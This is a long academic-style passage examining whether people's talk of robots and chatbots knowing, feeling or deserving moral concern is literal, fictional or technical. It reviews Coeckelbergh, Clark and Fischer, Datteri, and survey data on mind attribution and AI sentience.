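What speakers mean matters most to philosophers who think that the way people talk helps to give robots their moral standing. On the usual approach to moral standing, as Coeckelbergh describes it, a being has moral rights if it has a certain property, such as consciousness. He thinks people can't be so confident about this, because they have often been wrong about who counts, as they were about slaves and animals, and nobody can directly check what another creature feels.

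On Coeckelbergh's relational account, a thing's moral standing results from how people encounter it, treat it and talk about it. One of his examples is Kate Darling's research with hexbugs, small robots that don't look human. She asked people to smash the robots, and participants hesitated more if a robot had a name or a backstory. Coeckelbergh infers that, descriptively, a robot's moral standing depends on how people talk about it and to it. Spending time with a robot may matter less, since ten minutes with the robot Pleo made no difference to how people reacted to its torture.

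Darling's result is about what people are willing to do, though, which may differ from a being's moral standing. Slaveholders' talk of slaves as property affected how they treated them, but it didn't make the slaves any less able to be wronged. Coeckelbergh has to agree if he wants to say that people were mistaken about slaves, but it is unclear how he can if moral standing depends entirely on how people relate to a being. He draws the more modest practical lesson that people should be less certain about the moral standing of anything, including robots.

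He explains how talk could create moral standing using the philosopher John Searle's idea that a piece of paper counts as money only because people collectively declare that it does. Moral standing might work the same way. He also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of words depends on their use within a whole way of life, so no individual can change a robot's status just by choosing different words. He says people currently lack a socially accepted language for what they experience when a machine appears to suffer, because the language they have classifies the machine as a thing.

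If Noh is right, a defender of the relational account can treat people's talk as some evidence that robots know and decide things, but not that they suffer or can be wronged. People who say "you shouldn't hurt it" would only be voicing their own empathy, not granting the robot moral standing. This is a serious problem for the account if moral standing works like money, which has value because people actually accept it as payment. Robots would then have standing only if people actually granted it to them, and feeling empathy for them would not be enough.

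Coeckelbergh's account is compatible with the emotion view because it doesn't require people to believe first that a robot can suffer. He writes that people "create empathic bridges" to machines even when they hold theories that rule this out, and he counts those responses as part of the relation that gives rise to moral standing. "Poor Spot!" could therefore contribute to Spot's standing even if it expresses only pity. The emotion view would then be true of how people talk now. If they kept talking that way and changed how they treated robots to match, "it should not be harmed" might eventually mean the same thing when said of a robot as when said of a dog.

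## Are people going along with a fiction?

Someone at a puppet show can say that Punch is angry while knowing that Punch is a piece of painted wood. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people treat social robots in much the same way. In their view, a robot depicts a character, and people talk to and about that character while knowing that the robot is a machine.

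Clark and Fischer offer this idea to explain how people can chat with robots as if they were humans or pets, yet know that robots are made of metal, plastic and sensors. Holding both attitudes at once seems irrational.

### A toast from a robot with no arms

One of their examples involves Smooth, a robot that carries drinks. It drove up to three Danish adults, whom Clark and Fischer call Arne, Beth and Carl, and offered them a drink, speaking English. Beth took a glass of water from its back. Smooth turned to face her and said "Cheers!", and she lifted her glass slightly, said "Cheers" and laughed. Then, still smiling at the robot, she tilted her head towards the two men and spoke in Danish, which Smooth hadn't used.

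Clark and Fischer divide such a scene into three layers. The first is the physical object, a machine that moves and makes sounds. The second is the depiction, the same machine taken as representing somebody. Only some of its features count at this layer. Beth, for example, responded to Smooth's voice and ignored its lack of an arm to raise a glass. The third layer is the character depicted, a waiter who proposes a toast. Beth returned the waiter's toast, and a moment later she talked to her friends in Danish. According to Clark and Fischer, she was then treating Smooth as an inanimate object, since doing this in front of a person would have been very rude.

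That last step is weak. Parents discuss their toddlers in front of them, and tourists discuss a waiter in their own language, without thinking of the toddler or the waiter as an object. Human waiters also play a part. *Who's there*, one of the published commentaries on the article, argues that all social interaction involves depicting social roles. But a man playing a cheerful waiter may still have sore feet, so people could see that Smooth is depicting a waiter and still think it has a mind.

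The layers do explain how one name can refer to different things. A visitor can point at Michelangelo's *David* and say "that is marble", "that is a statue" or "that is David". In the same way, people can say that Honda's humanoid robot Asimo was manufactured in Japan, which is about the machine, or that Asimo likes to kick footballs, which is about the character. On this account, "Asimo is in pain" would also be about the character.

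### The same concept in a different kind of claim

If that is right, "pain" can keep its ordinary meaning when people use it for a robot. An audience must understand Ophelia's grief as ordinary grief to follow the play, but they aren't claiming that anyone in the theatre is grieving. Fictionalism therefore differs from the technical and emotion views, which hold that the word expresses something else when applied to a robot. Fictionalism can easily explain why people reasoned about the robot Jarvis's knowledge as they did about a human's.

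Many of these experiments, though, use fictional characters. Jarvis doesn't exist, so every answer about him is about a story, but so is every answer about the human version of Jarvis. The interesting hypothesis is that people also pretend that the machine has a mind.

The adults in Reinecke and colleagues' study said that Matt's push hurt Drew much more when Drew was a boy than when he was a robot, although both Drews were fictional. They apparently filled in the story with what they believed about boys and robots, as readers assume that the characters in a novel need to sleep even if the author never mentions it. So answers about a fictional robot can show what people think robots are like, unless the story already states the answer, as in "Jarvis knows this".

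In their reply to the commentaries, Clark and Fischer apply their account to Gray and colleagues' survey. They think that people were rating a character, because the survey described the robot Kismet using the word "his" and a mental verb. They expect that the ratings would have changed if the survey had asked about Kismet's machinery. The ratings probably would have changed, but a lower rating for the machinery wouldn't show that Kismet's mind was a pretence. People would also be less willing to say that Mary's nervous system is proud than that Mary is, even though Mary isn't a character.

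### Stepping in and out

If people are pretending that a robot has a mind, they should be able to stop and start again when they like, and they should deny that it has one when they step outside the pretence. They should also be able to feel real emotion, as theatre audiences do.

There is decent evidence that people can choose whether to play along. Clark and Fischer describe an experiment in which people had to guide the robot dog Aibo along a route. Aibo began by greeting them and asking how they were. One participant laughed and said "I'm good, and you?", while another paused for two seconds and said "Go straight." When members of the public typed messages to a robot receptionist, about half began with a greeting, and those who did were also more polite and more likely to make small talk. In the lobby of a concert hall, 78% of people returned a greeting from the robot Smooth, but only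 40% returned a robotic wheelchair's greeting in a laboratory. Clark and Fischer conclude that social responses to robots can't simply be automatic.

The psychologists Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi point out in their commentary that we would see the same variation if some people believed robots were real social agents and others didn't. People also differ in how they talk to their dogs. Some only give orders, but the owners who chat more probably aren't pretending that a dog is an agent. It would be better evidence of pretending if the same person switched back and forth, as Beth seems to have done.

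People may not fully control these switches. Förster and colleagues describe a man teaching the names of objects to a childlike robot called Deechee. At first he spoke to it roughly as one speaks to a toddler. He then decided to use mostly single words, because he thought this would suit its learning algorithm, and did so for several sessions. But when Deechee began saying "done" at the wrong moments, he told it "don't say done!" and explained that he was the one who said "well done". Förster and colleagues think that automatic reactions briefly overrode his decision.

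Clark and Fischer accept that some reactions are automatic, and say they are part of being immersed in any fiction. People at an IMAX film, for example, feel their stomachs rise when the camera passes over a mountain ridge. This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the first prediction. If people can start treating a robot as somebody without meaning to, their inability to stop at will no longer counts against the theory.

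On the second prediction, Clark and Fischer cite an online forum for owners of Aibo. Owners called it a "pal" and one of the family, but 75% of their posts also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". This shows that they knew Aibo was an artefact, but not that they denied it had feelings, because an owner who thinks Aibo literally gets lonely might still write about charging its battery. The puzzle that Clark and Fischer set out to solve has the same problem, since the two attitudes conflict only for someone who already thinks that no artefact can have a mind.

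Earlier researchers had asked people to what extent various gadgets, including a pillow that gives hugs, had minds of their own. Clark and Fischer are confident that people would have stepped outside the pretence and said no if asked whether the pillow "really or actually or literally" had one. That seems likely for a pillow, but less obvious for a robot that holds a conversation.

Clark and Fischer also argue from the meaning of "real". They define a genuine social agent as a living being, and add that saying people see a robot as a real agent implies that it isn't one. But a walker who sees a rope as a snake is mistaken, not pretending, and on the literal reading, people who ascribe minds to robots may be mistaken too. Malle and Zhao (2023) observe that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. Only the second claim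 bears on what people mean, because a robot could be a depiction and still fool everyone.

### Real tears and real rescues

The theory is consistent with people's emotional reactions to robots. Clark and Fischer cite an experiment in which 150 female students watched a five-minute scene from the film *Steel Magnolias* in which a mother speaks to her friends at her daughter's funeral. About 20% of the students cried, and the rest showed bodily signs of sadness. They were sad about the mother, not about Sally Field, the actress who played her. People who pity the robot dinosaur Pleo when somebody tortures it could likewise be pitying a character.

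Eng and colleagues reply that the idea of depiction hardly matters once people are face to face with a robot. They compare robots to the actors in a haunted house, who make visitors scream even though the visitors know werewolves don't exist. The comparison seems to support Clark and Fischer's view, since these visitors would laugh if asked whether the werewolves were real.

Eng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people had to switch off a robotic cat after learning that this would wipe its memories and personality. When the cat asked whether they were really going to do it, some pleaded with it: "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!" This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people normally answer characters when they are pretending. For example, when the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen had his dummy ask his daughter Candice to go dancing, she said "Great idea!"

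People's actions toward robots are harder to explain as a response to fiction. Blatter and Weber-Guskar point out that emotions about fiction barely move people to act. Someone frightened by *The Shining* tenses up but stays in the cinema. Yet soldiers have risked their lives to save robots they worked with, and have held a funeral for a robot that cleared mines. Clark and Fischer had imagined a woman who calls an ambulance when a forklift truck injures a man, but takes her time contacting the owner when the truck hits the robot Asimo. Blatter and Weber-Guskar object that this is only a guess about how she would behave. Even if the guess were right, it wouldn't tell us much, because someone convinced that Asimo was in agony would still have no reason to call an ambulance.

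Clark and Fischer answer that people sometimes act on their feelings about characters, and Clark admits to shouting "Watch out!" at crime films on television. But shouting isn't dangerous, so it doesn't explain why anyone would risk their life to save a robot. A better explanation is that a mine-clearing robot protects soldiers, so they have a reason to save it whatever they think about its mind. Blatter and Weber-Guskar defend the theory differently, suggesting that people may distinguish the machine from the character in their thoughts but not in their feelings, especially when the robot is physically present.

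Some philosophers doubt that strong reactions to machines involve false beliefs or require an effort to pretend. Anyone can see that a cartoon face is sad without imagining much or believing that the drawing suffers. People can't help describing even the simple geometric shapes that move about in Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 animation in psychological terms, as Mollema (2024) notes in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User With Calvino's Literature Machine*. Hardly any of these people can think that a triangle has feelings. And a man who cries at a film and then laughs at himself has stopped being absorbed in the film without changing his mind about whether the heroine exists.

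On this view, "the robot is sad" may just describe how the robot looks and acts. That is plausible when the speaker is watching a robot droop and whimper, but less so when participants answer a questionnaire about whether a robot they have never seen can feel pain, because they have no looks or actions to describe.

### Puppets without visible strings

A puppet's strings, or a ventriloquist sitting beside the dummy, remind the audience that a person is in control. Caruana and Cross argue that robots give no such reminder. In many experiments, a hidden operator controls the robot while participants believe it acts by itself. These participants may simply be mistaking the robot for an autonomous agent rather than playing along with a fiction.

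Clark and Fischer compare these experiments to *The Wizard of Oz*, in which the Wizard speaks through an enormous head hanging from a wire. They call the head a ventriloquist's dummy, but Dorothy didn't know that it was one until she unmasked him. Similarly, most of the children who met the robot Robovie rejected the suggestion that somebody was controlling it. They could still have been pretending that Robovie had feelings, but unlike a ventriloquist's audience, they didn't know that a person was operating it.

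Chatbots are even less like puppets, because people consult them about the real world. The philosopher Fintan Mallory nevertheless defended fictionalism about chatbots in 2023. He argues that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning, because it has no intention to communicate, and that users make believe that the sentences mean something. Such pretence can still convey facts. The philosopher Kendall Walton gives the example of a person who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The speaker pretends that Italy is a boot to say where a real town is.

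Mallory's proposal is about the chatbot's words, but what users say about its mind could work the same way. Someone who tells a friend "It knows a lot about tax" might be using make-believe to say that its answers about tax are usually right. Fictionalism would then be very close to the technical view, because the speaker is pretending in order to say something true about the machine.

Mollema sees an important difference between chatbots and fictional characters, which is that people perceive chatbots as agents, and chatbots respond to each user personally and take part in daily life more than any novel or film has. People have long fallen for characters in novels and games, and one man in Japan married a video game character. But Mollema thinks that people who treat chatbots as human are mistaking a machine that produces language for a real user of language, in which case they mean what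 they say but are wrong. They may be a minority, at least when it comes to feelings, since Chen and colleagues' participants rated chatbots' emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

### Children, and a category between living things and artefacts

According to Clark and Fischer, children use dolls as pretend characters by the age of two. By three or four, they can switch between giving stage directions, such as "Pretend I'm a witch", and speaking as the character. Clark and Fischer therefore expect children to treat robots as toys for make-believe. But children don't understand fictional worlds as adults do until they are at least seven, and Clark and Fischer say it is an open question what children of each age understand about robots. A young child who says that a robot is sad could be pretending, could believe it, or might not clearly distinguish the two.

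Clark and Fischer also mention research by Severson and Woodard, who found that children who engage in more role play are more willing to attribute human qualities to both robots and animals. The result for robots would make sense if the children were pretending, but because it also holds for animals, role play may just make children readier to believe in other minds.

One sign of pretending is that people hold back. For example, children who pretend to eat plastic fruit don't bite into it. Friedman and Tasimi explain that this test is hard to apply to robots. A child who treats a robot less considerately than a friend may be holding back because it is only a game, or may sincerely think that robots have simpler minds and matter less.

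When Kahn and colleagues asked children whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% wouldn't commit themselves. One child said that "he's half living, half not". In 2006, Melson, Kahn and others had suggested that such machines might belong to a "new ontological category", neither simply alive nor simply artefacts. Artefacts in this category would seem to think and feel, could be friends, and may have some moral claim to kind and fair treatment.

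Clark and Fischer see no need for a new category, since a child who is thinking of both a lifeless machine and a living character might well say "half living, half not". They explain some of the children's other answers in the same way. Since 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, at least 49% must have said both. Clark and Fischer suggest that the character had the feelings and the machine could be sold. But as Friedman and Tasimi point out, people also buy and sell pets. A child who thinks that a puppy has feelings and can be sold is thinking only of the puppy, and could think of Robovie in the same way.

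Förster and colleagues favor the new-category view, arguing that people think of robots as a separate kind of thing even before they meet one. To help settle this, researchers could let children spend fifteen minutes with a talking hand puppet and then ask them whether it is alive. If about 38% wouldn't commit themselves, the theory of depictions would explain the answers about Robovie well. If nearly all of them said no, children would seem to be putting robots in a different category from puppets.

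### Can anyone wrong a character?

A spectator can pity Ophelia without thinking that anyone in the theatre has been wronged, so fictionalism can explain why people feel sorry for a robot they don't regard as a moral patient. It can also explain some moral judgments, because the spectator can say that Hamlet treated Ophelia badly, using "badly" in its ordinary sense, while talking only about the play.

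Readers who condemned Dr Richardson for stabbing the robot George could have been judging him within the story in this way. But they condemned him about as strongly when George had no emotions, so pretending that George was a victim doesn't seem to explain their judgments.

Children can pretend that a real person has harmed a pretend victim, as when a child shouts "You hurt Teddy!" at a parent who has sat on a toy bear. So the children in the Robovie experiment could have been pretending even though the robot, the closet and the experimenter were all real. But a child normally drops such an accusation when the game is over, and these children judged Robovie's treatment in an interview afterwards. The interviewers asked whether Robovie was alive, whether a person could own it and whether somebody had been controlling it, all of which invited the children to stop pretending. About half still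 judged that it had been wrong to put Robovie in the closet. Some of them may have kept pretending throughout, but they would have had to do so for a long time.

Friedman and Tasimi propose moral concern as a test of whether people see robots as real agents. If people want robots to have rights or better treatment for the robots' own sake, and not because they worry about property or about cruelty spreading to humans, they probably do see robots that way. A lack of concern wouldn't show the opposite, because people might still think that robots have very limited minds. In their reply, Clark and Fischer quote part of this commentary and discuss what "genuine" means, but they don't address the test.

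People's concern for the robot would also have to persist outside the pretence, which is hard to establish. Asking people to give something up isn't enough, at least with children. Children in Reinecke and colleagues' study gave real tokens to a robot in a story, but gave about as many to a toy bear. It would be stronger evidence if adults who had just agreed that the robot was only playing a character still said that someone had wronged it.

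## What do people answer when asked whether a robot's mind is real?

In 2020, a year before she published the stories about the robot Ray, Banks asked people outright whether a robot has a mind. The answers seemed to clash with how people had interpreted the robot's behaviour.

Banks ran five tests of theory of mind with three robots, some more human-like than others, and with a human. One was a false-belief test. In a typical false-belief test, someone moves an object without a character seeing, and people predict where the character will look for it. The other four tests concerned white lies, intentions, and emotions in a face and in a voice.

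People interpreted the robots' behaviour much as they interpreted the human's, as long as the robots gave similar, readable social cues. But about 60% said the robot had no mind, and people's answers were unrelated to how they interpreted its behaviour. Banks suggested that people's considered views about robots may compete with their automatic social reactions.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. In the tests about intentions and facial expressions, only about 10–20% of participants mentioned mental or emotional states in their explanations. If most people explain a gesture without mentioning thoughts or feelings, whether a robot or a human makes it, the two will get similar results even though few people have attributed a mind to either.

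People also don't always treat robots like humans in such tests, as the title of *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) indicates. Failing normally means predicting that the character will look for the object where it really is. An adult might predict this for a robot because they assume its sensors track the object.

### Attributing a belief to a robot

Datteri thinks researchers often move too directly from what people say about a robot to what they attribute to it. He asks what makes it true that someone has attributed a mental state. Suppose John says that NAO, a small humanoid robot, believes an object is an apple. John could have attributed that belief without saying anything, and he could say the sentence without meaning it, perhaps to mislead a bystander. Treating the robot as if it had a mind doesn't determine whether he has attributed a mental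 state either. Someone who runs away from a robot may well think it wants to kill him, but he could think the same while standing still.

Datteri concludes that a person attributes a belief to a robot if and only if the person believes that the robot has it. This conflicts with the common claim that people can attribute mental states to robots without taking a view on whether those states are real. It is hard to see how anyone could hold a belief non-literally, even though people can speak non-literally.

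This is partly a decision about how to use the word "attribute". Other researchers use it to mean describing something in mental terms, so they can still say that people attribute wishes to a moving triangle without believing that it has any. But on either usage, a tick next to "the robot knows" doesn't show what the participant believes.

Datteri then lists what John might believe about NAO when he says that it believes the object is an apple.

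| Stance | What John believes |
|---|---|
| Realism | NAO really has this belief. |
| Eliminativism | NAO does not have this belief. |
| Reductionism | NAO is in a non-mental state that makes the remark reasonable. For example, its object detector has produced the output "apple". |
| Fictionalism | NAO has this belief in a story that John and a child are making up. |
| Agnosticism | Nothing either way about whether NAO has this belief. |

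A person can hold some of these stances at the same time. An engineer who is sure that robots have no beliefs may still say "NAO believes it's an apple" because of what the object detector is doing. John can also take different stances towards different mental states, so he could be a realist about what NAO knows and an eliminativist about its pain.

Reductionism corresponds to the technical view, and Datteri cites Clark and Fischer's account of robots as an example of fictionalism. No stance corresponds to the habit and emotion views, because they concern what leads people to speak this way. Someone who says "poor thing" out of pity could hold any of the five stances.

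Datteri treats instrumentalism separately. An instrumentalist decides to talk about NAO's beliefs because doing so helps predict what NAO will do. People can adopt this policy without believing anything about NAO's mind.

This draws on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. Belief is involuntary, since people can't choose what strikes them as true, whereas acceptance is a decision to treat something as true for some purpose. In Datteri's example, a man sees a dog in his living room and can't help believing that it is there. His doctor tells him that he is hallucinating, and he accepts this and goes to hospital, although the dog still looks real to him.

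Participants can also accept a claim just for the sake of a questionnaire. For example, some may have agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution because the story had said so.

### What a denial counts against

People can use a word in its ordinary sense to say that it doesn't apply, so denying that robots have minds is not in itself evidence against the literal reading. Sytsma's participants seem to have used "pain" in its ordinary sense when they said that a simple robot couldn't feel pain because it was metal.

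Denials do matter if they come from people who have also said that the robot knows or feels something. If a participant agrees that a robot is sad, but says when asked that it isn't really sad, their first answer was probably non-literal, unless they changed their mind in between. The two answers have to concern the same state and come from the same person, because if a third of a sample says that a robot is sad and the other two thirds deny that it has feelings, everyone may be speaking literally and disagreeing.

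Few experiments meet both conditions. Stuart and Kneer's test with quotation marks came close to meeting them for the word "knew", and participants showed little sign of retreating from the literal claim. Banks's participants gave both kinds of answer, but she compared their interpretations of particular behaviour with their answers to a general question about having "a mind".

### Today's robots and possible robots

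Yes-or-no questions also force people who are unsure to pick a side. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) added an option for them in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*. They recruited 67 people who could read Swedish, aged 18 to 60 with a median age of 27, and excluded one who failed a control question.

Participants answered a questionnaire in Swedish by choosing which of three statements best matched their view. In English, the realist statement was "Today's robots have thoughts and intentions", the anti-realist one was "Today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions", and the agnostic one was "I don't know whether today's robots have thoughts and intentions". Participants then chose between similar statements about whether robots, including future ones, can have thoughts and intentions in principle.

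| Stance | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | 4.5% (3 people) | 18.2% (12 people) |
| Agnostic | 24.2% (16 people) | 30.3% (20 people) |
| Anti-realist | 71.2% (47 people) | 51.5% (34 people) |

The fall in anti-realism (p = .002) and the rise in realism (p = .003) were statistically significant. Part of the change may come from the wording, if the English translation is accurate. The anti-realist statement about today's robots is that they have no "genuine" thoughts, while the one about robots in principle doesn't include the word "genuine". Someone who believes that robots have a simpler kind of thought could therefore have chosen the anti-realist statement the first time but not the second.

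When given the chance to explain their choices, anti-realists mostly wrote that robots follow programs or algorithms and lack a biological basis or consciousness. Several said that robots can simulate thinking, but through a process fundamentally different from human thinking. If these people say that a robot is thinking, they presumably mean that it is simulating thought, which is close to what the technical view predicts. The three realists stressed that robots could count as thinkers depending on how one defines thinking. Their answers give only weak support to the literal reading, since a loose enough definition would include even a pocket calculator.

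Participants were asked about robots in principle twice, and in between they rated 15 claims meant to make them reflect, such as "Thinking requires a nervous system" and "Insects can think". Sixty of the 66 kept the same stance: 31 of the 34 anti-realists, 19 of the 20 agnostics and 10 of the 12 realists. Thellman and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that people were reporting what they believed rather than what they merely accepted, because they think reasoning changes what people accept more readily than what they believe.

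This is weak evidence. People often drop ordinary beliefs when they learn something new, for example when a departure board shows that their train has left. The 15 claims gave participants no new information about robots, so they had little reason to change their answers, whether those answers reflected a belief or a policy. Participants may also have repeated their answers because it would look odd to switch after a few minutes. The researchers call the reflection phase short and generic.

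The exact percentages also shouldn't be given much weight, because the sample was only 66 people recruited by convenience. More important for the question of meaning, the study asked only about "thoughts and intentions", words the researchers chose to avoid asking about feelings. The results therefore don't show whether people think robots feel or know things. Chen and colleagues' participants readily said that chatbots know and remember things but largely denied that they have thoughts and intentions. Most of Thellman's anti-realists might therefore have agreed that a robot literally knows where the door is.

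### Having a mind and having mental capacities

Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, distinguish perceiving a mind from ascribing one. Perceiving a mind, in their sense, means picking up on particular mental capacities, which people begin to do as soon as they meet another agent. Ascribing a mind means deciding that the thing has one, which gives it the status of a being rather than an object.

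A reanalysis of six studies covered 967 participants who had met or watched Ray, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Participants rated whether Ray had each of 20 capacities, including feeling happy, telling right from wrong and moving on its own, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). They also answered yes or no when asked whether Ray had "a mind".

| What Ray did | Participants | Capacity for feeling (1–7) | Said Ray had a mind |
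|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind tests, at a distance | 125 | 2.68 | 30% |
| Theory-of-mind tests, in person | 74 | 3.73 | 53% |
| Socialising, tasks and play | 106 | 2.55 | 47% |
| Moral and immoral acts | 176 | 3.01 | 38% |
| Morally ambiguous acts, first study | 76 | 3.36 | 55% |
| Morally ambiguous acts, second study | 410 | 3.50 | 56% |

(The published figure for the first study is 70%, but the statistics reported alongside it fit only 30%, so the counts for "yes" and "no" have almost certainly changed places.)

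Overall, about 48% of participants said that Ray had a mind. This is hard to reconcile with the older view, which Koban and Banks trace to Nass and Moon, that people uniformly deny that machines have minds, even after treating them socially.

It is also far more than the 4.5% of Swedish speakers who were realists about today's robots. The lack of a "don't know" option can't explain the whole gap, because even if all the Swedish agnostics had said yes, the total would have been only 29%. People may find it easier to attribute a mind to a particular robot that has just talked to them, or to one that a person is secretly controlling, than to "today's robots" in general, which the Swedish participants may have taken to mean machines like robot vacuum cleaners.

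Ratings of Ray's capacity to feel best predicted a "yes". Among people who gave the same ratings for Ray's other capacities, each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds of ascribing a mind by 1.76. For someone with an even chance of saying yes, that would raise the chance to about 64%. An extra point for capacities such as perceiving and moving multiplied the odds by 1.40, though this effect was significant on its own in only one of the six studies. Ratings of social and moral abilities made no reliable difference.

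These results suggest one way people could consistently deny that a robot has a mind while accepting that it knows things. If "a mind" suggests feelings to them more than knowledge, their "no" is mostly about feelings. Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, found a similar division when 115 Americans rated a robot on 21 capacities. Ratings of "knows things" rose and fell with those of "makes decisions" and "recognizes objects", while ratings of "has a mind of its own" rose and fell with those of "has emotions", "has consciousness" and "has beliefs". However, having "a mind of its own" isn't quite the same as having a mind, because it also suggests wilfulness.

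The link with feeling doesn't show which judgment comes first. Koban and Banks point out that people may decide that Ray has a mind and then raise their ratings of its feelings to match. Their data also separate perceiving from ascribing less clearly than their theory does. Participants gave both answers on a questionnaire after watching the robot, and someone who rates its capacity to feel happy has had as much time to reflect as someone who answers yes or no. The studies compare people's judgments about particular capacities with their judgment about the mind as a whole.

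### Polls about experience in AI

Larger surveys have asked more directly about feeling, though mostly about AI in general rather than robots with bodies. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one experiences the world, for example by seeing, hearing, or feeling pleasure or pain.

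Some respondents estimated the chance that AI systems with such experience would exist by given dates. The median estimate that they already existed in 2024 was 5% among the public and 1% among AI researchers. For 2034 the medians were 30% for the public and 25% for researchers, and for 2100 they were 60% and 70%. The averages for 2024 were well above the medians, at 16% for the public and 12% for researchers, so a minority must have given much higher estimates than most.

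Few people who put the chance that AI has experience at 5% would answer "yes" if asked whether it does, but they haven't ruled it out. The survey gave everyone one definition of experience, covering both humans and machines, and people applied it to AI without apparent difficulty. They thought AI probably doesn't meet it now but probably will by 2100. We would expect these answers if people had a single concept of experience and were unsure what it applies to.

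Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no capability on the list that most AI researchers thought required it. So a typical researcher could say without contradiction, and mean literally, that a machine without subjective experience had judged a case, but most of the public could not.

Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports nationally representative surveys of Americans between 2021 and 2026. In 2026, about 17% thought that some current AIs were sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, a difference within the margin of error. The share who saw AI as having emotions and feelings was higher in 2023 than in 2021 but had fallen back by 2026.

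AI systems became much more capable over those five years, and far more people used them. If people judged sentience by what a system can do, the 17% should have grown. It didn't, which makes more sense if many people deny feelings to AI because of what it is, like the respondent who called AI tools "non-living". The lack of growth also counts against the idea that people get into the habit of talking about AI's feelings by using conversational systems, since they had used these systems much more by 2026.

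Both surveys also asked about moral treatment, but only on the assumption that an AI can feel. Someone can therefore agree that a sentient AI would deserve respect without believing that any existing AI can be wronged. The share of Americans who agreed that sentient AIs should be treated with respect fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% in 2026, according to Sentience Institute, and support for welfare standards fell from 59% to 51%. Dreksler and colleagues found that both the public and researchers were divided over whether AI systems with subjective experience should have their welfare protected for their own sake. So not everyone would treat a machine as a moral patient, even on the assumption that it can feel.

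### Second thoughts about a robot with some keys

Koban and Banks raise the possibility that people deny a robot has a mind because they think that is the sensible answer. Someone who has just chatted with a simple machine as if it were a person may feel they have broken a norm and be unwilling to report that they saw a mind in it.

People may also have conflicting responses. Like the man who sees the dog, a person watching Ray might be unable to shake the impression that it is disappointed, while accepting that machines have no feelings. They would mean "disappointed" in its ordinary sense both when they spontaneously said "it's disappointed" and when they later denied it. This would fit the literal reading, even though they would reject their first remark on reflection.

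Both explanations suggest that people first see a mind in the robot and then decide it isn't there. Baker and colleagues argue that people sometimes first see no mind and then decide there is one. They cite earlier research in which people who answered quickly distinguished more sharply between humans and machines than people who took longer.

Their own two experiments looked at cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas. In the first, 122 Americans watched a 34-second video in which a woman finds a door locked, looks for her keys, and turns round to see a small robot holding a key ring. Participants then rated statements about the robot, such as "has intentions" and "has consciousness", on a seven-point scale. Afterwards they rated their own unease, including whether they would go back and change some of their answers.

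People who reported more dissonance credited the robot with more of a mind (a standardised effect of 0.29, where 1 would mean that the two rose in step). This could be because calling a robot conscious made people feel sheepish, which would support the idea that they were breaking a norm. So in the second experiment, the one with 21 capacities, the researchers also measured dissonance before people saw the robot, straight after a writing exercise about God or baseball. That earlier dissonance also predicted higher ratings (0.24), and the ratings can't have caused it. A general tendency to feel conflicted doesn't explain the result either, since the dissonance people reported about the preceding days and weeks made no difference.

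The "normative reasoning" in the paper's title refers to the writing exercise, in which participants argued for or against a widespread belief, such as that God exists. The experiments didn't test whether participants gave the answers they thought they should. Arguing against the belief lowered ratings of the robot's mind in the first experiment and raised them in the second, so it is hard to conclude anything from the exercise.

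Even the people who changed their answers mostly moved from one degree of disagreement to another. The average mind rating was 2.45 in the first experiment and 3.11 in the second, both below the midpoint of 4. Baker and colleagues collected these answers in 2016, when few of their participants could have had a real conversation with a machine. To test whether people are hiding a belief in robot minds, researchers could ask half of them anonymously and the other half in front of a robotics engineer. If embarrassment explains the denials, more people in the anonymous group should say that robots have minds.
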